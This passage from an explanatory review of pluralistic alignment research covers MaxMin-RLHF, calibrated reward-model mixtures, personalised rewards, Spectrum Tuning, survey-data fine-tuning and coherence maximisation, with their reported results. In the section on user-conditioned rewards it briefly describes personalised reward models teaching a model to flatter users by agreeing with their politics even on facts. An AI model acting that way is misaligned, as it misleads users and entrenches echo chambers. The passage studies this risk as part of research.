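The base models were better at playing survey participants, while the tuned models were mostly better at estimating percentages. For the two larger models, the tuned version's estimates were closer to the survey than the base version's interviews were. A researcher who needs only the percentages should ask a tuned model, and one who needs realistic individual replies should use a base model. As with the names of US states, tuning seems to make a model's answers less varied without removing its knowledge of the distribution.

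When the models played members of particular groups, such as Democrats or Protestants, the base models understated the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models exaggerated them about twofold.

*SimBench* (2025) adds that base models predict people's answers best where opinion is divided, while tuned models do best where people agree. One would expect this if tuning mainly concentrates a model's answers, because a concentrated answer is accurate when most people share it.

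### Raising the worst-off group's reward

A developer who wants one model to serve several groups must decide how to trade their interests off. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose in response to their impossibility result, maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximise over π: the minimum over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

Suppose one policy gives two equal groups benefits of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.55 and 0.5. The first has the higher average (0.6 against 0.525), but MaxMin-RLHF chooses the second because its minimum is higher. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues describe a family of rules between these extremes:

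w = (average of b^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here b is each person's benefit and α sets how heavily the rule penalises inequality. At α = 0 the rule gives the ordinary average, and as α grows the result approaches the smallest benefit anyone receives. At α = 2, the two policies score 0.45 and 0.52.

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for each group, but the developer doesn't need to know which raters belong to which group. An algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each rater to the one that makes that rater's choices most probable. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Policy training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the policy to raise that group's reward.

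Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B with 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, half from each of two groups. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted every rater into the correct group. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's standards, preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group (%) | Second group (%) |
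|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| One reward, equal groups | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| One reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0 | 45.4 |

The middle row is a fairer baseline than the last row, where the gap is largest, because MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal groups. MaxMin-RLHF beats the middle row by about four points for the second group. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

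The method has to compare rewards between groups, but each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so adding ten points to every reward in one group could stop that group from counting as the worst off. The maximin rule also gives a very small group with extreme demands as much influence as a large one. The result is still a single compromise, which may not fully represent any group's view.

### A mixture of policies

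A developer can train several policies that each take a different side instead of looking for one compromise. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) do this in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* without dividing people into groups. They object that preferences depend heavily on context, and that people with the same recorded characteristics can still disagree sharply.

Their criterion is pairwise calibration. For any two responses, the share of reward models that prefer the first should equal the share of raters who do. If 60% of raters prefer response a, then three of five equally weighted reward models should prefer it too. The error to minimise is:

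average of (share of reward models preferring a − share of raters preferring a)²

A small number of reward models can be enough, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need to question everyone. If a developer could copy the preferences of k raters chosen at random, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters it would be at most 0.01, a typical error of at most ten percentage points.

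In practice the developer doesn't know any rater's full preferences, so the algorithm builds the mixture one reward model at a time. The first model learns from the share of votes for each response, not just the majority's choice. Each later model learns from the errors that remain, and the algorithm then readjusts all the weights.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. On held-out prompts, mixtures of two to four reward models often had a lower error than is possible for any single reward model that predicts one side of each comparison with certainty. Gains tapered off at around six. The single-model baseline is weak because such a model has an error of 0.16 when it predicts the majority's choice on a 60/40 split, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can predict the split exactly. The advantage of a mixture is that each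 reward model represents a consistent view and can be used to train its own policy. The researchers did not train those policies, but they did check that the reward models ranked 100 candidate responses differently.

A finished mixture could serve all three aims. The system could show the user an answer from every policy, select the policy that matches the user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight.

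However, pairwise votes don't fully determine how people rank responses. Suppose half of all raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and nobody's favourite is B. If raters were spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair would still split 50/50, but B would be the favourite of a third of them. Pairwise data cannot distinguish these populations, so a perfectly calibrated mixture could still be wrong about how many people like each response best.

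### Rewards conditioned on the user

A personalised reward model adds the user, u, to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u). The input u can be a written profile or a list of numbers learned from the user's earlier choices. This gives the reward model some of the information that Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. In their college chatbot example, the model could reward mentioning the Pell Grant only when the student is from a low-income family.

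The approach needs enough data about each person, and a new user has provided none. The data can also mislead. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people can choose only among the responses they are shown, that engagement isn't the same as approval, and that preferences change over time.

A more serious objection is that personalisation rewards flattery. If a user has always preferred replies that agree with their politics, an accurate personalised reward scores agreement higher, even on matters of fact. Halpern and colleagues warn of echo chambers and keep their mixtures small so that nobody gets a policy tailored to them alone. This limits the problem, but users can still choose whichever policy agrees with them. A stronger safeguard would be to personalise tone, length and matters of taste, while keeping facts and the range of views on contested questions the same for everyone.

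Personalisation also can't replace the other aims, because a system can predict each user's preferences perfectly and still never tell any of them that other people disagree.

### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) changes the training data so that a model learns to match many different distributions. Its dataset covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' survey answers, poems in a set form and draws from random distributions.

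Each training example describes a task, then lists many outputs from the same source in random order. One example might describe a survey participant and then list that person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns to predict only the outputs. It has only the description to help it predict the first output, so it does best by spreading probability over all the plausible answers in realistic proportions. For later outputs, it can use the earlier ones to adapt to the particular person or source. Training omits the description 20% of the time, which makes the model rely on the earlier outputs, and uses a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

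They trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on data from sources not used in training. The table averages the results for the three models. Mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution, and the other columns give the number of distinct valid answers in 100 attempts.

| Model | Mismatch | Valid answers, description only | Valid answers, with three examples |
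|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary tuned version | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning, from pretrained model | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning, from tuned version | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

Spectrum Tuning improved the match with the target in 10 of 21 comparisons with pretrained models, made no significant difference in 10 and worsened it in one. The mismatch scores understate its practical benefit because they ignore probability given to text that isn't a valid answer. Pretrained models gave about half their probability to such text, while the tuned models gave less than a tenth. The method also works on a model that has already lost variety (last row).

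Spectrum Tuning improved steering less. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey from their earlier answers, Gemma was 42.1% accurate in its pretrained version, 40.4% in its tuned version and 42.6% after Spectrum Tuning.

The same study found that ordinary tuning makes models worse in a way that standard benchmarks don't detect. On tasks where the model had to adapt to new information about a person or source, tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in seven. On general tests of ability, given in the same format, it reduced accuracy in only two of 24 comparisons and increased it in eight. Examples could still help the tuned models use existing knowledge, but were less effective at overriding the models' prior predictions.

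Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a good chatbot. On general tests, its models do about as well as the pretrained models but worse than the tuned ones. They also often fail to follow precise instructions, such as to answer in five words.

### Training on measured opinions

When survey results exist, a developer can train a model to reproduce them directly. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) give the model a question and a description of a group, such as people living in the southern United States. They minimise the forward KL divergence from the group's real answers to the model's probabilities for the answer options.

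They trained on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center and tested on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. For Llama-3-70B, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's predictions and 22 groups' answers was 0.160 with the best prompt and 0.096 after training. Giving every option equal probability scored 0.208, while a random resample of the real respondents scored 0.033. Training closed about half the gap between the best prompt and the real respondents. Modular Pluralism scored 0.279, worse than equal probabilities, so a system built to collect several perspectives can still be poor at predicting how common they are.

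Models trained to simulate survey responses seem to generalise less well to new questions than to new populations. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), they did slightly worse on unseen questions than on unseen countries.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, October 2026) examined what else changes. Jo trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model on 70% of a set of 1,506 questions about US opinion. On unseen questions, the trained model's average distance from the survey results was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole set. Adjusting the original model's sampling temperature reduced its distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the survey results in advance.

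Training on one topic, such as religion or the environment, also improved the match on nearly every other topic. The gains were largest when the topics were related. For example, training on questions about COVID-19 greatly improved answers about trust in institutions.

The training had its own alignment tax, lowering MMLU scores in almost all the subjects Jo plotted. In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people respond to prompts such as "name something people read". MMLU scores rose, but the model got worse at creative writing. It cut off about a third of its short stories and regularly told the set-up of a joke without the punchline.

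Training a model to match survey answers doesn't guarantee that its conversation becomes more representative. Jo found no noticeable change in the model's free-form replies after this training, including those about the death penalty and universal healthcare. The model had learned better probabilities for the answer letters A to D, which may never benefit a user who asks for an essay.

### Coherence maximisation

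Survey data are scarce for many groups, so *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, June 2026) uses what a pretrained model already knows about a group. The method starts with survey questions and random answers for a country such as Turkey. A program changes the answers one at a time and tends to keep changes that make each answer easier for the pretrained model to predict from the others. The finished list then goes into a chat model's prompt as examples of that group's views.

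With Llama-3.1-70B, these inferred answers worked about as well as real ones. The chat model predicted a country's most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time with inferred examples and 71.2% with real ones. For US political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When Mahbub and colleagues made the inferred answers less coherent but kept the same proportion correct, accuracy on both surveys fell by about eight points, which supports the claim that coherence matters as well as correctness.

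But this steers the model towards a group's majority. The survey tests count only the most common answer as correct, so if 55% of a country gives one answer, a model could score 100% without ever expressing the views of the other 45%.

A coherent set of answers can still be a stereotype. The method brought no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or US political independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. For three of the countries where the method performed worst, the researchers supplied real answers to the four questions where the model was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. The gap was smaller for Britain (76% and 61%) and Indonesia (61% and 54%). These tests took the answers from existing survey data and used one random seed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

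### Whose views count?

All these methods need someone to choose a population, and a chatbot with users around the world has no obvious one. It could represent its users, the citizens of one country or everyone on the internet, and the proportions would differ for each. Wu and Bodhwani reply that developers should always state which population they mean, so that others can check the claim and dispute the choice.

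A model can also match a whole population while being badly wrong about groups within it. In one of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour a policy. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right. Checking smaller groups can reveal such errors, but leaves less data for each estimate. If 1,000 respondents are divided evenly by two genders, five age bands and five religions, each group has only 20 people, and an estimate of 50% has a standard error of 11 points.

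Steering a model by group invites stereotyping, as the twofold exaggeration in Grief-Albert and colleagues' interviews shows. Wu and Bodhwani propose testing whether steering actually brings the model closer to the group:

improvement = distance from the group before steering − distance after steering

Suppose 60% of a group support a policy. If a model expresses support 50% of the time without steering and 90% with it, steering has moved it in the right direction but too far. The gap between the model and the group has grown from 10 points to 30, so the improvement is −20 points. They also recommend including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way, because a model that produces unwarranted differences there is relying on stereotypes.

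Distributional pluralism has the same problem with harmful views as preference matching. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest first restricting the model to reasonable answers, but someone then has to decide which answers are reasonable. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme reward models from a mixture without losing too much calibration. This guarantee is weak where people are divided. At one setting, a reward model counts as extreme only if it disagrees with raters more than three times as often as the best possible one does. If the best one disagrees with them a third of the time, no reward model can count as extreme, because it would have to disagree more than 100% of the time.

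Overton pluralism carries the opposite risk, false balance, in which a fringe position appears beside a well-supported one as if the two had equal support. The roadmap proposes stating how much support or certainty each view has. For the most sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than any mixture of views, but caution that an answer that seems neutral can still be framed in a biased way.

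### Ambiguity or disagreement?

People may give different answers because they understood a request differently, and a clarifying question can then resolve the disagreement. Suppose someone asks, "Is this curry too hot?" Half of the raters think the question is about temperature, and all say no. The other half think it is about spice, and split evenly between yes and no. The combined votes show only 75% no and 25% yes, an entropy of 0.56.

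If the model asks which meaning the user intended, the entropy falls to zero when the answer is temperature and rises to 0.69 when it is spice, for an average of 0.35. The clarifying question therefore removes about 38% of the uncertainty, and the rest is a real difference in taste. A training method that treats the whole 75/25 split as disagreement would preserve responses based on a misunderstanding as if they reflected a minority view.

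To decide when to ask the user for direction, a model needs an accurate estimate of how well it understands them. In the *Spectrum Tuning* study, the tuned version of Gemma misjudged its own accuracy at predicting individuals' survey answers by an average of 22 percentage points. After Spectrum Tuning, the error was less than one point. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues argue that an accurate estimate matters most for AI agents, which should act alone only when they are justifiably confident about what the user wants, and otherwise ask.

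A clarifying question can establish what the user needs, even though it can't make the residents agree about car-free streets. Someone writing to the council may want one side argued well, someone undecided needs to see all the main positions, and a campaigner planning for a vote needs to know what percentage of residents hold each one.
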